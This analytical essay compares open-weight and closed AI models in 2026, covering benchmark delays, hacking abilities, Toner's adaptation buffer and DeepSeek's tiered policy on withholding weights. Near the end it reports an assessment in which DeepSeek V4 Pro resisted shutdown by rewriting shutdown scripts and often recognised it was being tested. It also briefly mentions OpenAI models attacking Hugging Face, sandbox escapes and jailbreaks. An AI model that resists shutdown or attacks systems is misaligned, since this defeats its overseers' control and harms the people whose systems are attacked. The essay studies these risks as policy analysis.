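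If closed models improve by *v* points a month and open models follow *d* months later, the score gap is roughly *v × d*. GLM-5.2 was nine points and 3.4 months behind, so closed models were improving by about 2.6 points a month. If they had been improving half as fast, the same delay would have left GLM-5.2 only 4.5 points behind. The score gap can therefore grow because closed models are improving faster, even if the delay stays the same.

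A single release can also change the gap. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, another combined score, Epoch AI puts Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, at 151.6, 6.1 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which widened the gap to 7.8 points.

The delay is steadier, but it depends on what is tested. CAISI and UK AISI also examined GLM-5.2, and their results put it four to almost seven months behind closed models.

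| Source | What the test covered | Closed model at a similar level | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| CAISI | Overall ability | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| UK AISI | Long attacks on simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |

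UK AISI gives the last result less weight because the test used only a few networks. UK AISI also could not tell whether the model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not follow a long plan. Users had noticed a similar weakness in R1 during long conversations.

### Estimates up to August 2026

The first estimates of how far DeepSeek trailed closed models came from Anthropic. In January 2025, Amodei put V3 seven to ten months behind, and that spring Clark put DeepSeek as a whole six to eight months behind. Both men had a commercial reason to emphasize the gap, but CAISI later found a similar one. It judged that V4 Pro matched GPT-5, which OpenAI had released more than eight months earlier.

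Epoch AI found a much shorter delay for open models in general, estimating in October 2025 that they had trailed closed models by three months on average. Its November 2024 analysis had put the delay at about a year. Most of the difference between the two estimates must come from the method rather than from R1 narrowing the gap, because the three-month average covers January 2023 to October 2025, which includes nearly all of the period covered by the earlier estimate.

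The newer method is fairly generous to open models. For each day, Epoch takes the best open model and finds the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It rescores the models on many random samples of the benchmark results, and counts the open model as having caught up if it wins in at least 5% of them. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January 2026, and GPT-5 had scored 150.0 the previous August. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either score, so this rule would probably count GPT-5 as matched, while a direct comparison of the two scores would not.

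Epoch AI found an average delay of four months for January to May 2026, or six months if an open model had to score strictly higher than the closed one. The increase from three months to four is smaller than the two-month difference between these results, so it is weak evidence that open models were falling further behind. The average score gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Four months therefore looks like a low estimate. Epoch also warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more for the public ones, and that closed developers don't always release their best models.

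The October 2025 estimate also included a score gap of about 7 points, which is not directly comparable with the later figure of 8 because Epoch evidently changed the scale in between. Epoch described the 7 points as similar to the difference between o3 and GPT-5, but those two models are less than 3 points apart in its May 2026 table.

Open models seem to have gained ground in hacking. UK AISI measured a delay of six to ten months for models released from January to September 2025, and four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026. The research group Lyptus measured 5.7 months on its own hacking tasks, according to The Decoder. In August 2026, Webster described "roughly six months" as the consensus in Silicon Valley about the leading Chinese models. That seems a fair summary, though the delay can be three months on a general index and eight for a particular company.

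By this standard R1, which came four months after o1-preview, was an ordinary open release.

### Open models at the end of 2026

The Artificial Analysis index gives the fullest record of how the score gap changed during 2026. Scores from different rows of the table below are not always comparable, because the company changes the tests. In July, for example, Kimi K3 scored 57, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found it comparable to GPT-5.5. In September, it scored 44 on a revised index.

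The April figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), and the September figures come from the company's post, which the newsletter The Code reproduced. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) gives the October scores, from the day Moonshot launched that model. The December gap comes from EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

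| Date in 2026 | Best model with open or promised weights | Best closed model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April | Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro, 54 | GPT-5.5, 60 | 6 |
| 17 June | GLM-5.2, 51 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | 9 |
| September | GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, 44 | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, 53 | 9 |
| 23 October | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 55 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | 3 |
| 4 December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Leading closed models | 11–12 |

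In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which were all at 53. Only Opus 5.5 scored higher. Willison wrote that no model with open or soon-to-be-open weights had scored so high relative to the frontier before. Moonshot was selling access to the model but had not yet released the weights, which it had promised by 4 November.

The closed developers widened their lead again within weeks. By 17 November, when Artificial Analysis published *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, Claude Fable 5.2 was first and the new GPT-6.2 Astra second. On 4 December EconoTimes reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points. On a different measure, the Progress Index, it had matched a closed American model within 93 days. Kimi K3.1 Pro was in much the same position as GLM-5.2 in June, about three months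 behind the closed models but with a much lower score.

Something similar happened to R1. It looked level with o1, but OpenAI released o3-mini and Deep Research within two weeks. Open models look closest to the frontier shortly before the leading labs' next release, so a comparison made then suggests that the gap has closed. R1's near-parity was temporary in this sense, although other open models have since come about as close.

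DeepSeek itself fell further behind. In April, V4 Pro was 2 points behind the best open models and 8 behind GPT-5.5. A version of V4 Pro from August scored 36 in September, 8 points behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 and 17 behind the leaders.

The newer open models are also good at more kinds of work than R1 was. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work", whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that built Anthropic's revenue. "No one" must be an exaggeration, since American companies rushed to host R1. But R1 matched closed models mostly in contest mathematics and short programs, so the five-week delay on those tasks and the three-month delay across a business-oriented index don't really measure the same thing.

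### Amodei's crossover point

In January 2025 a developer could still get huge gains by spending $1 million on reinforcement learning instead of $0.1 million. Amodei called this a "crossover point" at which several companies could briefly make good reasoning models, before the leaders raised their spending on reinforcement learning to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

Taken literally, the forecast was wrong. Twenty months later, Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba, Xiaomi and DeepSeek were all publishing strong reasoning models. They were also still making gains from post-training, the training after the base model is finished, which was supposed to become too expensive. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "every gain comes from post-training". *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*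 (Franzen, 2026) reports that Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro from Kimi K3 in the same way.

Amodei's forecast looks more accurate if it meant that companies like DeepSeek would not keep up with the leaders. DeepSeek never again matched a major closed model within five weeks. Epoch AI scores DeepSeek's V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, at 146.5 and OpenAI's o3 at 147.3. The scores are nearly equal, but by then o3 had been on sale for seven and a half months, and OpenAI had announced it more than eleven months earlier. An open Qwen model from Alibaba had already come within 1.5 points of o3 in July 2025.

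Even on this reading, rising costs should have made the delay longer over time, and there is little evidence that they did. One possible reason is distillation. Amodei's argument assumed that Chinese companies would have to pay for everything the leaders had paid for, but they did not have to if Anthropic is right that they relied heavily on outputs extracted from Claude. Smuggled chips may also have helped. The cost of achieving any given result may also have fallen fast enough to offset the higher spending at the frontier.

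### Abilities that stay dangerous

A six-month delay is much less reassuring to someone worried about a particular dangerous ability than it may be to a company racing its competitors, because the ability is just as dangerous when a second company gets it.

Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* uses this distinction to make a general argument that does not depend on R1. Some policies target the frontier, for instance by limiting how many countries can train the most capable models of the day. Training such models keeps getting more expensive, so chip controls have a reasonable chance of working. Other policies target a fixed ability, such as helping a novice bring down a power grid or engineer smallpox in a garage. The first model with such an ability may be enormously expensive, but matching it gets cheaper every year, so a control that started with a few large companies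 would eventually have to cover anyone with a good gaming computer.

Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which bombs need less and less uranium. Inspectors could begin by watching enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch everyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $10,000 today would cost about $770 in a year and $59 in two. Some abilities get cheaper faster. The cost of answering 75% of the questions correctly on a doctoral-level science test fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. At 13-fold a year, it would have fallen at most about 47-fold.

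This example is about the cost of using a model, while Toner's argument is mainly about the cost of producing one. Amodei guessed that the cost of production falls by a factor of 4 a year. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, only the cost of using it matters to outsiders. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a finding from August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year.

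Toner was answering Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed keeping dangerous models from malicious users by tracking chips, securing weights and building better safeguards. Toner agreed that terrorists would try to use such models and that a single attack could be catastrophic, but thought that trying to keep the models from them indefinitely would fail and would require ever more intrusive surveillance. Toner was equally critical of advocates of open models who argue only that control is impossible, since the danger would remain even if they were right.

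Toner instead proposes using the "adaptation buffer", the period between when people can clearly foresee that AI will have a dangerous ability and when that ability becomes widely available. During that time, power grid operators could overhaul their security and software companies could build the new models into their defences. Governments could stockpile protective equipment, improve disease monitoring and require companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers.

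The buffer can differ in length from the delay that Epoch and UK AISI measure. It can start before any model has the ability. Toner thought the buffer for biology had already started because OpenAI had written in its system card for Deep Research that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats. The buffer can also start late if a company keeps a dangerous model secret and nobody outside knows to prepare.

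Toner supports the existing arrangement, in which the newest models are closed and open equivalents follow months or years later, and would accept limited efforts to lengthen the delay. On this view, the value of withholding weights depends on how much defenders do during that delay.

### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic put something close to Toner's idea into practice on 7 April 2026. It announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was exceptionally good at hacking, and launched Project Glasswing, which gave access only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. The model had found old flaws in widely used software, including the OpenBSD operating system. Anthropic wrote that such abilities would soon spread to less careful actors and that the fallout "could be severe". Webster recounts that it later sold a less capable version to the public.

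Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and found Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend. These benchmarks mostly measure how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. On the earlier trend, a closed model with this score would have appeared in about November 2026, and an open model six months behind would have appeared in about May 2027. In its study of GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, UK AISI cautioned that its results could not predict whether open models would make a similar jump.

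An open model may have done so within about five months. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August under the title "Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities", and its weights were public by early September. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued a few weeks later that GLM-5.3 had crossed the Mythos threshold "by all measures". He quotes and reconsiders that argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026).

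"By all measures" is too strong. On 16 October, Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Counting back from the article's date gives mid-March to mid-April, which just about includes the announcement of Mythos Preview. Counting back from the announcement of GLM-5.3 gives January or February, when the best closed models were much weaker at hacking. So GLM-5.3 may have matched Mythos Preview, or only something like Opus 4.6. Either way, open models had come much closer to Mythos than the old trend implied.

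Lambert originally went further, arguing that because there was little public sign of harm more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos itself in April. But when Z.ai released GLM-5.3, defenders had already been using Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws for about five months. If that head start worked, one would expect little harm in September, so the lack of visible harm is weak evidence about what an open release in April would have done. A month is also a short time for criminals to learn a new tool, and the public would probably not hear which model they had used.

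A rush of disclosures then revealed critical flaws in widely used software, including GitLab, a platform where companies keep their code. People in the industry called it "Black October". Lambert became less sure, and wrote that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and forced change in how the industry works with software. Lambert also reported that more people and money were going into repairs and that the specialists who respond to attacks were under strain. Disclosures are an ambiguous sign, because a successful buffer would also produce many of them as defenders found and reported flaws that attackers could then no longer count on.

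The repairs also carry a risk, because Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before the corrected browser reaches its users, and anyone who reads the fix can work out what was wrong. On 29 October Epoch AI reported that its researchers had used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks made it possible to copy files from the computer of anyone who visited a prepared website in an unpatched browser. If that price fell 13-fold a year, it would be $77 in late 2027 and $6 in late 2028.

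As Lambert pointed out, an attacker still has to get the victim to visit the website. But if every published fix becomes a set of instructions for attacking people who haven't updated yet, defenders have to shorten the time between writing a fix and installing it, as well as find the flaws. For a hospital with old equipment, installing fixes quickly can be much harder than finding the flaws.

Defenders with access to the best closed models still had better tools than anyone who relied on open ones. On 10 November Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, which the company says is better at finding flaws (Kovacs 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). Toner expected such tools to help in some cases but did not think having the better model would be a sufficient defence.

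### When there is too little time

Toner concedes that a buffer may be too short. If AI improves very quickly, society may face several new threats within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil. Toner does not "particularly like our chances" in that case. Some defences also take much longer than six months. Building the capacity to produce vaccines quickly takes years, and so does replacing old computers in a power grid.

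Toner also worried that someone might discover a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking. GLM-5.3 is close to an example. Z.ai trained it from the same base model as GLM-5.2, only two months after releasing GLM-5.2's weights. Z.ai had the original base model and a great deal of computing power, so the improvement doesn't show that an ordinary user could have done the same. But it supports Mowshowitz's warning about what further training can add to a released model. Defenders who plan their schedule around the best open model's current score may have less time than they think.

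Toner observed that many people who publicly argue for permanent control of dangerous models would, if pressed, settle for delaying open releases by a year or two. That would make their disagreement with Toner fairly small. But nearly every delay measured in 2025 and 2026 was shorter than a year, so even this modest aim would require open-weight developers, most of them Chinese, to wait much longer than they have been.

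The buffer between a closed model and its open equivalent also does nothing in itself about loss of control, in which the danger comes from the AI system rather than its user. Toner limits the argument to misuse for this reason. People have long experience adapting to dangerous tools, but none living with machines more capable than themselves. The buffer may not help at all, because a closed model could do the damage first, while its developer is still testing it. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July although nobody had published their weights.

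## DeepSeek's conditions for withholding weights, December 2026

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of a policy under which it would keep some models' weights private. It also repeated its commitment to open weights, and most of its models would probably still qualify for release. Before then, DeepSeek had seemed the best evidence for an assumption many people made after R1, that some capable developer would always publish its weights, since Mowshowitz had warned in early 2025 that DeepSeek meant to release even human-level AI.

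DeepSeek did not have a strong record on safety. Five months earlier, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* had given failing grades to three companies: DeepSeek, the American company xAI and France's Mistral.

### What DeepSeek now requires

DeepSeek assesses four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Harmful manipulation means persuading or deceiving people on a large scale. Loss of control covers models that copy or improve themselves, and models that people can no longer reliably steer or shut down.

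The fullest account of the rules comes from 程 (2026), in the Chinese article *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* ("DeepSeek has just rewritten the rules! Not every model can be open-sourced"). In each risk area, DeepSeek's testers ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, illustrates the second question with deception, where DeepSeek distinguishes being able to deceive people from tending to do so. The lack of such a tendency is less reassuring in an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the model can fine-tune it to behave differently.

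DeepSeek approves models for online service and for weight release separately. The filters on its servers do not come with a downloaded model, so the company tests every candidate for open release without them. R1, for example, gave far fewer safe answers on HarmBench without its filter.

DeepSeek also compares each candidate with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models available through an API, and uses the results to place the candidate in one of three tiers.

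| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, safeguards, testing without filters, consideration of a phased release, committee approval |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Red-line analysis that documents a safety margin, committee approval |

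A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek will not accept. The safety margin is the distance between that line and the risk that remains after safeguards. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's policy refers to categories of red lines from a framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing. If DeepSeek finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it can postpone the release, substitute another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

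DeepSeek's new ethics committee approves L2 and L3 releases. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, the committee has at least seven members from the company's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and may invite outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek also requires the teams that evaluate a model to be independent of those that manage its release. But the committee will presumably still include people who want the model to succeed commercially.

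### One model in three tiers

DeepSeek assigns a model a separate tier for each risk area (TechNode, *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights*, 2026), so the model's overall ranking doesn't decide how strictly the company treats it. The scores below are invented to show how this could work. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and has no such numerical scale.

| Risk area | Candidate | Strongest open model | Leading closed model | Tier |
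|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 62 | 55 | 80 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological harm | 71 | 60 | 70 | L3 |
| Harmful manipulation | 40 | 50 | 65 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 30 | 35 | 50 | L1 |

The candidate's average score is 50.75, close to the open models' 50 and well below the closed models' 66.25. The strictest rule still applies, because a model only has to reach the closed models' level in one area to trigger it. DeepSeek therefore could not publish these weights without a documented safety margin in chemistry and biology.

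L3 would not rule out a release, because DeepSeek might conclude that a model matching the leading closed models still falls well short of the red line in biology. DeepSeek could also retrain the model without some of the biological data until its score fell below 60. The model would then be L1 in biology, and only the L2 conditions for hacking would remain. Or DeepSeek could withhold the weights and sell access to the model behind filters.

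### When the standard depends on other companies' releases

Only the red lines are meant to be absolute limits. The tiers determine which models DeepSeek must check against them, and the tiers depend on what other companies have released.

This could allow one permissive developer to weaken the standard for everyone, though that is an inference from the rules and nobody has reported a case of it. For example, in one risk area the strongest open model might score 60 and the leading closed model 90, with the red line at 75. A DeepSeek model that scored 78 would be L2, and the required analysis should show that it was over the line. If another company then published a model that scored 80, after little testing, DeepSeek's model would become L1 and would no longer need a red-line analysis. If every developer used the same rules, a release by the least careful one could exempt the others' models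 in the same way.

The strongest open models are already quite capable at hacking, as Epoch AI's researchers showed when they used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox. A DeepSeek model slightly worse than GLM-5.3 at hacking would be L1 in that area.

DeepSeek could defend the rule on the grounds that a model slightly worse than one already in circulation adds little risk, but the worse model may be much cheaper to run. At the costs UK AISI measured, an attacker could make nearly 39 attempts on a simulated network with DeepSeek's V4 Pro for the price of one with GLM-5.2. V4 Pro got less far in the attack, so it would count as the safer model under a tier based on ability alone.

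DeepSeek has at least recognised that small risks can add up. 程 reports that the company will record each release's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one. Özcan and colleagues had criticised OpenAI for considering only the marginal risk of gpt-oss. But it isn't clear how large a cumulative contribution would have to be before DeepSeek held back a model, or whether cumulative risk could stop an L1 release at all.

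The boundary of L3 moves too, rising as closed models improve. An ability that once put a model in L3 may later put it only in L2, although it is no less dangerous. The boundary could also stop rising. 刘 reports that Anthropic postponed the start of its next model's training from November to January for safety reasons, and that OpenAI paused some internal training. If the leading companies slowed down, or kept their best models from customers, while DeepSeek carried on, DeepSeek's models would reach L3 sooner.

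### What outsiders could check

DeepSeek promises to state in each model card which risks it assessed, what the main results were and why it decided to publish. It does not promise to publish the full safety-margin analysis for its most capable models. Outsiders could therefore know that DeepSeek had found a margin but be unable to judge whether it was large enough. They might learn even less about a model that DeepSeek withheld, because they could not test its weights.

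程 doubts whether anyone yet knows how to quantify such a margin. That is a fair defence of expert judgement, since a precise limit on a biology test would mean little if nobody knew how the score related to making a weapon. But judgement is easier to distort than a precise limit, and 刘 questions whether companies will keep safety promises they wrote themselves when these conflict with their commercial interests.

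The test without filters may also be too easy to pass. OpenAI tested gpt-oss by fine-tuning it for harm. If DeepSeek only switches off its filters and leaves the refusal training in place, it will underestimate what some users could get from the model. 程 does report that L2 releases should favour safeguards that still work after publication, which would protect better if DeepSeek can find any.

Concordia AI published a test of V4 Pro about a week before the policy came out. DeepSeek commissioned the test and agreed the fee in advance, but could not change or veto the findings. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that the August version has weaker dangerous abilities than both the best open and the best closed models in every area tested. If DeepSeek's own testers agreed, the August version would presumably be rated L1 throughout.

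Yet the same assessment contains a worrying result about loss of control. V4 Pro prevented its own shutdown by rewriting shutdown scripts in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. This is a tendency rather than an ability, so it would not by itself move the model out of L1. DeepSeek's testers are supposed to examine tendencies separately, but it is unclear what they would do about a result like this at L1.

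The 40% is hard to interpret because the model often recognised that it was being tested, particularly on the shutdown benchmark. It might have treated the scenario as a puzzle, or behaved better than it would have otherwise. Concordia AI also found that V4 Pro had little ability to copy itself or to act secretly for long. Such a model is unlikely to escape anyone's control, but the same tendency would matter more in a more capable one.

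The guardrails also made the model much harder to misuse. Jailbreaks that adapted to the model's replies lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, and guardrails improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gains in biology.

Concordia AI's assessment came more than three months after the release of the version it examined. Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* that Tencent, another Chinese developer, arranged outside tests of its Hy4 model before release. Outside tests can influence a decision about releasing weights only if they take place before the release.

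### Why Beijing had not stopped open releases

DeepSeek can rewrite its own policy, and the policy doesn't bind anyone else. But the Chinese government could stop all of the country's open releases, and people had speculated since R1 that it would. In August 2026, Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, tried to explain why it hadn't. Because officials had allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, Webster inferred that they did not consider the risks of those models unacceptable.

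Open models won China goodwill, brought its start-ups investment and talent, and undercut the prices of American companies while the US government was restricting China's supply of chips. They also suited companies with too few chips to serve every customer, because other people could run the models on their own hardware.

Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 left unclear how long this would last. Some listeners took his call to "encourage open source and openness" as support for open weights whatever the risk. Webster pointed out that the phrase comes from a 2017 government plan that predates large language models, and that Xi's next point was about security and control. Xi ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. Webster thought Beijing wanted both openness and control but had not yet decided how to balance them.

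Webster thought China was unlikely to ban open release to protect Communist Party rule, because dissidents with a capable model would still have to reach people through platforms that check identities and monitor what users write. A cyber disaster traced to a Chinese model seemed a more plausible reason, partly because it could damage China's reputation as Covid had. But Chinese officials already regarded their country as vulnerable to American hackers, so a somewhat better hacking model might not change their minds. A demonstration that a model could help create a pathogen might change them, although officials could instead require developers to remove certain knowledge from their models.

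Chinese officials may also have expected American companies to run into any new danger first, which would give Beijing time to block the next Chinese release. This applies Toner's adaptation buffer to Beijing, and it depends on the same delay between American and Chinese releases. Officials might have time to react if the delay were six months, but probably not if it were five weeks, as it was from the December version of o1 to R1.

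In October 2026 China proposed new export controls on AI. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argued that Beijing was making clear it could cut off its open models but was not doing so.

Developers also have commercial reasons to publish or withhold a model's weights. Earlier in 2026 Alibaba sold access to the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 and kept its weights private. Webster thought Alibaba, which runs a large cloud business, most likely wanted customers on its own servers. With Qwen 3.8 Alibaba went back to publishing the weights of its top models, and followed Moonshot in seeking a share of the revenue from other companies that host them. If such payments become common, publishing weights could itself become profitable, and a safety committee that recommended withholding them would be asking its company to give up more revenue.

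### What the policy changes in the argument over R1

People who used R1 to argue that withholding the weights of American models was pointless often assumed that a foreign developer would publish its own anyway. DeepSeek, which did the most to create that impression, has now named conditions under which it would withhold weights. Foreign release therefore looks less certain and more dependent on decisions that companies and governments can still change.

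The effect of one company withholding its weights depends on how many others could publish a similar model. In June 2026 Remler counted at least seven Chinese developers with capable open-weight models. If each of seven had an independent 50% chance of publishing a particular kind of model within a year, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.5⁷, or 99.2%. If DeepSeek withheld its model, the chance would still be 98.4%. But few developers can match the leading closed models in a dangerous area. If only two could, and one of them withheld its model, the chance would fall from 75% to 50%.

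In April, CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, so DeepSeek's decision does not currently matter that much, and the policy probably requires little sacrifice from the company for now. DeepSeek has not announced withholding a model under these rules. Its willingness to do so will be clearer once it has a model that it badly wants to publish and that its own experts consider risky.

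R1 would probably have been L2 in at least some risk areas in January 2025. It was the most capable open-weight model at the time, but Anthropic had found DeepSeek's model significantly behind its own in national-security tests. DeepSeek would have had to test R1 without filters and get the committee's approval before publishing it. The committee would very likely have approved it, since the available tests did not show that R1 was dangerous. The policy might have delayed R1 slightly, but it would not have prevented the shock.

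Opponents of releasing frontier models openly can point out that DeepSeek now accepts part of their case, since it treats publishing weights as riskier than selling access and agrees that some weights should stay private. They would hardly be satisfied with an internal committee that can still approve the release of a frontier model. The policy is much closer to what the threshold camp wanted, though Seger and colleagues also wanted governments to enforce such rules when the stakes were high. Advocates of open release keep most of what they had, including DeepSeek's permissive licence and its argument that defenders benefit from running models themselves.

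The policy also gives American companies a new reason to be careful with their weights. If one of them published a model near the frontier, the strongest open model would be more capable, and DeepSeek models that had been L2 could become L1. An American release could therefore make it easier for DeepSeek to publish a dangerous model of its own, though this is again an inference from the rules.
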